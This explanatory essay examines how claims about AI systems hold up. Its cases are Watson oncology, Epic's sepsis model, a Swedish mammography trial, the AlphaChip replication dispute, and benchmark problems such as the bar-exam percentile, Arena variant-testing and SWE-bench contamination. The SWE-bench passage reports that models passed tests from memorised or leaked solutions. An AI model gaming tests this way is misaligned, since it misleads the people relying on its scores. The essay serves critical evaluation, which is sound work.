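In July 2018 STAT published a second story, based on slides from two presentations that Norden had given inside IBM in the summer of 2017. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the slides contained customer complaints and criticism of Watson's training. One or two doctors had trained the system on cases engineers had put together, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases it needed. According to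 the slides, IBM had also designed studies to produce favorable results. In one example, Watson recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding.

IBM answered that it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software releases in the previous year. Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system testing and had not gone to real patients. It also defended the invented cases, saying old records reflect outdated standards of care and include only the treatments its own doctors chose. That is a reasonable argument for using them, but STAT reported that IBM was still saying it had trained Watson on data from real patients.

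The reporters established things that the published studies had not by speaking to a hospital that had turned Watson down, watching doctors decide what it would recommend, and reading what IBM's own staff had been told about its faults. They couldn't establish how often it gave bad advice, because a collection of complaints doesn't include a count of the cases that went well. Some users valued it. At one hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. IBM might have had a good case for claiming that Watson could bring one leading hospital's preferences to places without specialists, but it sold Watson on a much bigger claim. By August 2018, partners and customers had stopped or cut back more than a dozen Watson cancer projects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that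 its product is failing*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes that report and IBM's objections to it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often miss sepsis because its symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, added a program that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had tested it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program.

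The AUC, or "area under the curve," measures how well a score ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and four patients without it score 6, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't gives eight pairs. The patient who scored 8 ranks above all four patients without sepsis, and the patient who scored 4 ranks above three of them. Seven of the eight pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUC is 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

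External validation means testing a system on data or in places that its developers did not choose. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight of the 6,971 patients it raised alerts for had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up just 7% of the cases, but alerts are most useful for such patients.

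In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also defined the start of sepsis as the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Cases that doctors had already noticed could therefore count as successful predictions, especially since antibiotics were among the model's inputs.

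A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients shows how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results for the same model:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

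The first figure is higher than anything Epic had reported, so the low score in 2021 probably wasn't due to unusually difficult patients in Michigan. The model ranked patients well once doctors had begun to test and treat them, but barely better than chance before then. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. But hospitals were buying the model for early warning, and Epic's definition didn't measure whether it gave one.

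Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold that suits a team wanting to check many patients. It also said that customers could see the full formula, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Epic may be right about tuning, but then a hospital can learn little from Epic's figures about how an untuned model will perform. Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which the system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. That is possible despite a low AUC, because even a mediocre alarm can get staff to check on someone sooner.

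Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

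This time the developer's figures held up, but most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is. The results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the old model.

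### A randomized trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have differed only in how their mammograms were read. Swedish public and charitable bodies paid for the trial.

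*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that an earlier analysis of the trial had already found that screening detected more cancers with 44.2% less reading work. The 2026 analysis added the main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. They include tumors that the screening missed.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
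|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, which the researchers had defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. With an upper limit of 18%, it narrowly met that standard. The claim that AI reduces interval cancers by 12% therefore goes beyond what the trial established.

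The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have made them easier to treat, but some might never have caused harm. These results can't show how many were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

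Even so, the central claim held up well. Radiologists using the software found more cancers with much less reading and without raising more false alarms. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it doesn't show that the software could replace them. Trials are also slower than software development. This one began in 2021 with version 1.7 of the software, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

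### Which evidence is strongest

If the question is whether patients are better off, a randomized trial is the strongest of these designs, and the others follow roughly in this order:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Whether using the system changes results | Effects in other countries, with newer versions or over a longer time |
| External validation | Whether its predictions are right for new patients | Whether staff act on them, and whether that helps |
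| Blinded rating of written cases | Whether experts find its advice as good as their colleagues' | Whether the experts are right, and whether anyone would use it |
| Agreement study | Whether it gives the same advice as certain doctors | Whose advice is better |
| Interviews and internal documents | How a company built and tested it, and what staff knew | How often it fails |

The order is only a guide, because a strong design can be carried out badly. Epic developed and checked its first model on 405,000 patient encounters, but it counted sepsis from the moment a doctor acted, a flaw that more data couldn't fix. A single external validation can also mislead, since outside tests of that model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Internal documents rank last for measuring performance, but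 they may be the only way to learn that a company designed its studies to look good.

Sellers also have little reason to pay for the strongest evidence once customers are buying. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher who wrote a book on AI in health care, told STAT that regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require IBM to run a clinical trial of Watson. He said a trial was unlikely to bring in much more business, and a disappointing result would have been very bad news for the company.

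## Google's chip-design system: a replication dispute between experts

In 2021 Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that an AI system needed under six hours for a chip-design job that took engineers months. Other specialists tried to reproduce the result and found that older methods did better. Google's researchers replied that the critics hadn't run the system properly, and the two groups of experts still disagree.

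### How the system places macros

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A poor arrangement makes the wires longer, crowds them together and delays signals. Engineers used to try one arrangement after another, waiting up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate each.

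Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, works as follows:

1. It divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns.
2. It takes the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. A neural network gives each grid cell a probability, the system rules out cells where the macro would overlap something or crowd the area, and it picks one of the rest.
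3. When all the macros are in place, a faster method positions the standard cells in clusters. It treats the connections as springs that pull connected parts together.
4. The system scores the layout and adjusts the network to make choices that led to good scores more likely.

The score is −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density), so layouts with shorter, less crowded wiring score higher. To estimate the length of a connection, the system draws the smallest rectangle around the parts it joins and adds the width to the height. The score is a proxy for what engineers care about, which is speed, power and area after commercial software has wired the chip. The system uses a proxy because training takes tens of thousands of layouts, far too many to evaluate in full.

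The researchers first trained the network on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, which they called pre-training. They then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block.

### The claim in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their system's layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics." They tested the system on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU, and compared its layouts with the engineers' production layouts and with those from RePlAce, an academic placement program.

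The slowest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layouts than in the engineers' on all five blocks, and AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and less wire on three. But the total lateness of all signals was higher on three blocks, by 73% on one of them, so "comparable" was generous for that measure. By the researchers' limits on lateness and congestion, RePlAce's layouts were unusable for three blocks. But the researchers hadn't switched on RePlAce's option for optimizing timing, and it ran in less than an hour on one ordinary processor.

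The paper disclosed the 48 hours of pre-training, which the six-hour figure leaves out. Outsiders couldn't repeat the main comparison because the five blocks were confidential. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who had helped create RePlAce, nevertheless praised the work in a *Nature* commentary titled "Superhuman floorplans for microchips".

### The critics

Inside Google, the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee and several colleagues drafted a paper, "Stronger Baselines," reporting that AlphaChip lost to simulated annealing. This method from the 1980s makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps the improvements. Early in the run, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on the first decent one. The *Nature* researchers had also tested annealing and reported that AlphaChip beat it, so the two groups disagreed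 about how to set up annealing well.

Google declined to publish the draft in early 2022 and dismissed Chatterjee that March. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for raising concerns about fraud, and the two sides settled in May 2024. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) denies any misconduct. It quotes court declarations that a Google committee found the draft's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments" and that an internal investigator recorded the whistleblower admitting he had no evidence of fraud. Both statements came from Google's side of the lawsuit. Chatterjee alleged that the committee was chaired by people who reported to Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper.

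The main outside test came from Chung-Kuan Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in San Diego. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they compared AlphaChip with annealing, RePlAce, human experts, a commercial placer from the design-software company Cadence, and a newer program from Nvidia, and found that AlphaChip did not perform best.

Igor Markov, a chip-placement researcher and former University of Michigan professor, then combined both critiques with a close reading of the *Nature* paper. Markov (2023) alleged that errors in "conduct, analysis and reporting" had substantially undermined the paper's integrity, and accused its researchers of selective reporting. Goldie and colleagues answered that Markov gave no evidence for this. They also said he had not disclosed that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Communications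 of the ACM* published a version of the critique in 2024. The magazine's publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

### Google's objections and the second replication

Goldie and colleagues argued that the 2023 replication was invalid, mainly because it skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on old chip technology. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues responded with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed IEEE journal accepted in December 2025.

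The most important objection was that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the system. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, before it had ever seen a game. The San Diego group had explained, in a statement quoted by Communications of the ACM, that Google had released neither the 20 blocks nor the code for pre-training. Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training only means running the released code on several examples. However, Google had said in its own instructions that training from scratch gave results at least as good as the paper's.

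In August 2024 Google released a version of the network that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and the replicators used it in their second study. On a small processor design called Ariane, the pre-trained network reached a good layout no faster than one trained from scratch. But on a larger 45-nanometer design called BlackParrot, pre-training shortened the wires by 31%. On a version of Ariane enlarged fourfold, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network produced a usable result. Google was therefore right that leaving out pre-training had put AlphaChip at a disadvantage, at least on large designs. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip's wires on BlackParrot were about 15% longer than those annealing produced.

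The 2023 study used less computing power than the *Nature* paper, with 26 processes generating practice layouts instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. The second study used 256 processes but kept the eight graphics processors. Cheng and colleagues point to a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended eight, and argue that using more processes to generate practice layouts only makes training faster. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more graphics processors give better layouts, but its experiment stopped at eight, so it can't show whether 16 would do better.

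Goldie and colleagues were also right to question when training had stopped. The replicators had published training curves for four designs, and none had clearly leveled off. In the second study, they doubled the recommended number of training rounds from 200 to 400 and restarted failed runs. Some runs still failed, and two with identical settings on the same machine could end differently.

The last of the four objections was that the 2023 tests used 45- and 12-nanometer technology, while Google's blocks were at 7 nanometers or below, where wires get congested at lower densities. The second study added a version of Ariane, which is Google's only public 7-nanometer design, and three designs in an academic 7-nanometer technology. The table gives total wirelength in meters for these four designs, with AlphaChip starting from Google's pre-trained network.

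| 7-nanometer design | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane (estimated before wiring) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Ariane, academic technology | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group | 27.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip's wires were longer than annealing's and Cadence's on all four designs. The gap on the academic version of Ariane was too large to be chance, since nine AlphaChip runs from scratch averaged 1.01 meters and ten annealing runs averaged 0.90, and the results within each group varied by only a percent or two. Timing results were more mixed, and AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in more than half of the nine combinations of design and technology that the replicators wired up fully.

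AlphaChip used far more computing time than the other two methods. Cheng and colleagues count one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, following the *Nature* paper. On that basis, the 45-nanometer BlackParrot took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 900 with annealing and fewer than three with Cadence's placer.

The evidence also favored Google on some of the smaller objections. The 2023 study suggested that AlphaChip benefited from a rough starting layout made by commercial software, which had shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed that step on one TPU block and saw no loss. In their second study, Cheng and colleagues also found no benefit from the starting layout.

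Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with secret commercial software released years later. But Cadence had sold its placer since 2019, and versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 gave similar results.

The two sides also disagree about the proxy score. Among 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between the score and the final wirelength, but only 0.05 between the score and the delay of the slowest signal. At 0.05, the better-scoring of two layouts has the shorter delay only about 52% of the time. Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak proxy can still be useful, and that Nvidia researchers found similar measures do track final quality. The correlations may be low partly because Cheng and colleagues included only layouts that already had good scores. Annealing used the same proxy, so the proxy's weakness can't explain why AlphaChip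 lost to annealing.

Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of Google's objections, which goes a little too far. They still used half the computing resources that Google did, and they left out a newer method that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells. They left it out because they wanted to test the system in the 2021 paper, but someone choosing a tool today would want to know how the newer version performs.

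### What *Nature* did

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that editors were investigating. The journal retracted Kahng's commentary the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The retraction notice said that new information about Google's methods had changed Kahng's assessment.

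Goldie and colleagues say the investigation found entirely in their favor. They quote an editor's April 2024 message saying "there is little that actually needs correcting." That September, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum from the researchers describing their method in more detail. *Nature* can clear a paper of serious error without establishing that its method beats every alternative. Markov maintained that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed, Data Center Dynamics reported in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

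Google released code in January 2022, but two parts, including the one that calculates the proxy score, came only as compiled programs without source code. Google later added the pre-trained network and instructions for pre-training, but it has not released the TPU blocks. The critics' releases were also incomplete. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the files behind the 2023 study's 45-nanometer results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues have since published the data and scripts for their second study, although one of the technologies they used is still proprietary.

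### Google's own chips as evidence

Google's strongest argument is that it uses AlphaChip to design its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Google's Axion processors. The chipmaker MediaTek has also adapted the system. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, saying that the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and that its engineers took a long time to trust the system.

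Their answer is persuasive. Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of TPU is good evidence that it produces usable layouts. It doesn't show that annealing or a commercial placer would have done worse, because nobody can see the layouts those methods would have produced for the same blocks.

Google made a comparison of that kind in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer in charge of the block ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This was a sensible test, much like MYCIN's blinded one. But Google has published only the totals, and says the vendors' licenses forbid a public comparison. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks than on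 the replicators' designs, in which case both sets of results could be right.

Other companies now offer similar evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its own AI chip. Such results also need to be compared with what the best existing tools would have done on the same circuits.

### A test both sides could accept

The dispute is a clear case of the experimenters' regress. When AlphaChip lost in 2023, Google's researchers concluded that the replicators had run it badly. A win for AlphaChip would have been the obvious proof of a competent run, but the two sides disagreed about whether it should win. Each correction allows a further objection, because no two groups will have identical chips, settings and computers.

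The replicators could partly check whether they had run AlphaChip properly, because Google had published the proxy score from its own best run on its public Ariane design. Google's score was 0.787, where lower is better. The replicators got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained network, so on this design they ran AlphaChip at least as well as Google had. Annealing scored 0.750, with about 14% less wire. This is the best evidence against the claim that AlphaChip beats older methods, though it comes from a small design, and the public files lack the information needed to check timing.

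To settle the broader question, both sides would have to agree on the designs, the measures and the computing budget before running any tests. Each group would run its own method, so neither could blame a bad result on the other's setup. The budget should include pre-training, perhaps divided by the number of blocks that benefit from it. A neutral group would wire up all the layouts with the same commercial software, without knowing who made them, and report every run, including failures.

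*BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) already provides a shared test with three levels of measurement, from a quick estimate of the length of the wires between macros to the speed, power and area of the finished layout. Suitable designs to test are harder to find. Goldie and colleagues say there are no open ones for the most advanced manufacturing processes. If the vendors agreed, Google could let a neutral group run annealing and commercial placers on its confidential blocks and publish only the relative results.

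Nobody has published such a test. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results in any journal or conference. In December 2024 the editor-in-chief of the ACM had publicly invited Google's researchers to submit their technical reply for peer review. Research on the approach continues, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats the question in its title as open.

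## Benchmark scores and leaderboards

Most people learn what a new AI model can do from its benchmark scores, or from leaderboards, which rank models publicly by score. The scores are often correct, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from them. A developer may compare the model with the wrong group of people, or report the luckiest of many attempts. The answers may have leaked into the training data, or the test may not measure the ability it is named after.

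### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work, and GPT-4 scored about 298. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, this would be a comfortable pass even in Arizona, which requires a high score of 273.

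GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam was less certain than its pass. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. A chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 people were retaking it and 284 were taking it for the first time.

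Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates based on the average score of first-time takers and an assumption that scores follow a bell curve. By that estimate, 31 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. So 69 pass, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is what its conversion chart shows for a score of 300.)

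All four rows describe the same performance. July takers or first-timers are a fair comparison for the claim that GPT-4 would beat most people who sit the exam. The last row is the right comparison for a claim about lawyers, though it still covers only an exam, not legal work. "Nine out of ten test takers" was true only of a group that few readers would have had in mind.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the original test, defended the 90th-percentile figure. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, since they thought the pandemic had set law students back. Adjusting for those factors might raise the figure a little in any row of the table, but it wouldn't make February's test takers the right comparison.

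Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 scored 75.6%, against 75.7% originally. The written score is harder to trust because the graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers instead of using the official scoring guides. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

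GPT-4's result was still impressive for 2023. By Martínez's figures, its predecessor GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile of first-timers, so even after the correction, GPT-4 scored 60 percentile points higher. Later models are far stronger, and the percentiles are now useful mainly as an example of why the choice of comparison group matters.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its predicted chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The operators look for the ratings that make the votes they received most probable.

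In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when Arena's operators added it. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the first model to please voters, and they tightened their rules. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

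That month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the Arena. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before launching Llama 4, and that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best result. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites this as a case of influential developers distorting a popular ranking.

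Reporting the best of several results raises the expected score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose every variant deserves a rating of 1400, but luck in the voting pushes each result up or down by 10 points with equal chance. A single variant averages 1400. With two variants there are four equally likely outcomes, and the better result is 1410 in three of them, so the better one averages 1405. Real voting errors look more like a bell curve. With about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the typical error is about 10 points, which gives these averages:

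| Variants tested | Average rating of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1400 |
| 2 | 1406 |
| 10 | 1415 |
| 27 | 1420 |

A 20-point lead is small, since it means winning about 53% of votes. But it can span several places on the leaderboard when several top models are only a few points apart.

The Arena's operators replied that every developer was welcome to test models before release, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to test more than others. They also said they publish a rating only for the released model, and don't let anyone simply report the highest score from private testing. This second point answers the problem of luck well, provided people keep voting after the release. If the rating uses only new votes, the chosen variant should fall back to 1400. If 10,800 new votes are added to the original 1,200, the 20-point bonus shrinks to about two.

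Collecting new votes on the chosen variant doesn't remove the advantage of testing many variants when they really do differ. A company that tests 27 can pick the one voters like best. Its higher rating then reflects a real gain in appeal to voters, though that gain might come from a friendlier style as easily as from better answers. New votes also couldn't have fixed the Llama 4 rating, because they would have given a more precise rating of the experimental version, not of the model Meta released.

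### Leaked answers and broken questions

A benchmark score alone doesn't show contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. One way to check for it is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model does worse on them. The new questions may be slightly harder by accident, so it helps to give both sets to people who have seen neither. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, while the people score 70% and 68%. Extra difficulty explains about two points of the model's 12-point drop, and memorization probably explains the other ten.

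Researchers at Scale AI wrote a parallel test of this kind in 2024 for a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Some models did several points worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both. The coding results were more worrying. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes work in which models recalled the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and up to 53% of the time for code from elsewhere. Some of that gap could arise because the benchmark's projects are better known, but a test-taker shouldn't be able to recall the paths so well in either case.

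Each SWE-bench task is based on a problem that somebody reported in a real software project and a developer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, writes its own fix, and passes if that fix satisfies hidden tests. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which kept 500 tasks out of 1,699 after three engineers had reviewed each one. Developers soon treated it as the standard measure of coding ability.

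In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function to have a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to problems that the model hadn't been told about. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more flaws.

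Unlike the flawed tests, which made scores too low, contamination made them too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only its identification number. OpenAI showed examples without saying how many tasks each model had memorized, so the audit establishes that the models had been trained on some of the material but not how much this raised their scores.

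The highest score was 80.9% at the time of the audit, and it had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Models probably passed some of these from memory, because an arbitrary function name is hard to guess. Newer models may also have become good at guessing what a project's developers would want, or the engineers may have overestimated the difficulty of some tasks. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 rely on memory. The model solved 31 tasks that the company had thought nearly impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

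OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, by OpenAI, reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated check flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty. Some tasks were too easy because their tests accepted incomplete fixes. A separate audit described in *Beyond Passing Tests* found that models had been exploiting leaked solutions and did substantially worse once these were removed.

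Engineers took months to find these faults because a total score doesn't show them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every question, so that outsiders can spot questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Its researchers have collected more than 10.7 million such results from 444 models. Published questions leak more easily into training data, however, so some evaluators keep them private or keep adding new ones. Keeping questions private works only if the developer can't see them either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on it, according to Branford and Kraft.

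### Do the scores measure what people say they measure?

A benchmark with sound questions and no leaks may still have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice science test may not show "graduate-level reasoning." In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for this problem. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that 53.4% of them offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models. More than half also used a disputed definition of the ability being tested, or didn't define it. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be good, but its users have to take that on trust.

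Companies then choose which results to show. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) collected 267 launch documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta published between January 2023 and October 2026. Excluding human exams, leaderboards and undescribed internal tests, it counted 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies had reported. With so many available, a company can pick the ones that make its model look best, which inflates the impression of the model much as choosing among private variants does.

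A missing score doesn't prove that a company is hiding something. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or for the mathematics test MATH-500. The best models had scored above 90% on MMLU for some time, so the test no longer distinguished between them. Companies can also drop a test for strategic reasons, and readers usually can't tell why a score is missing.

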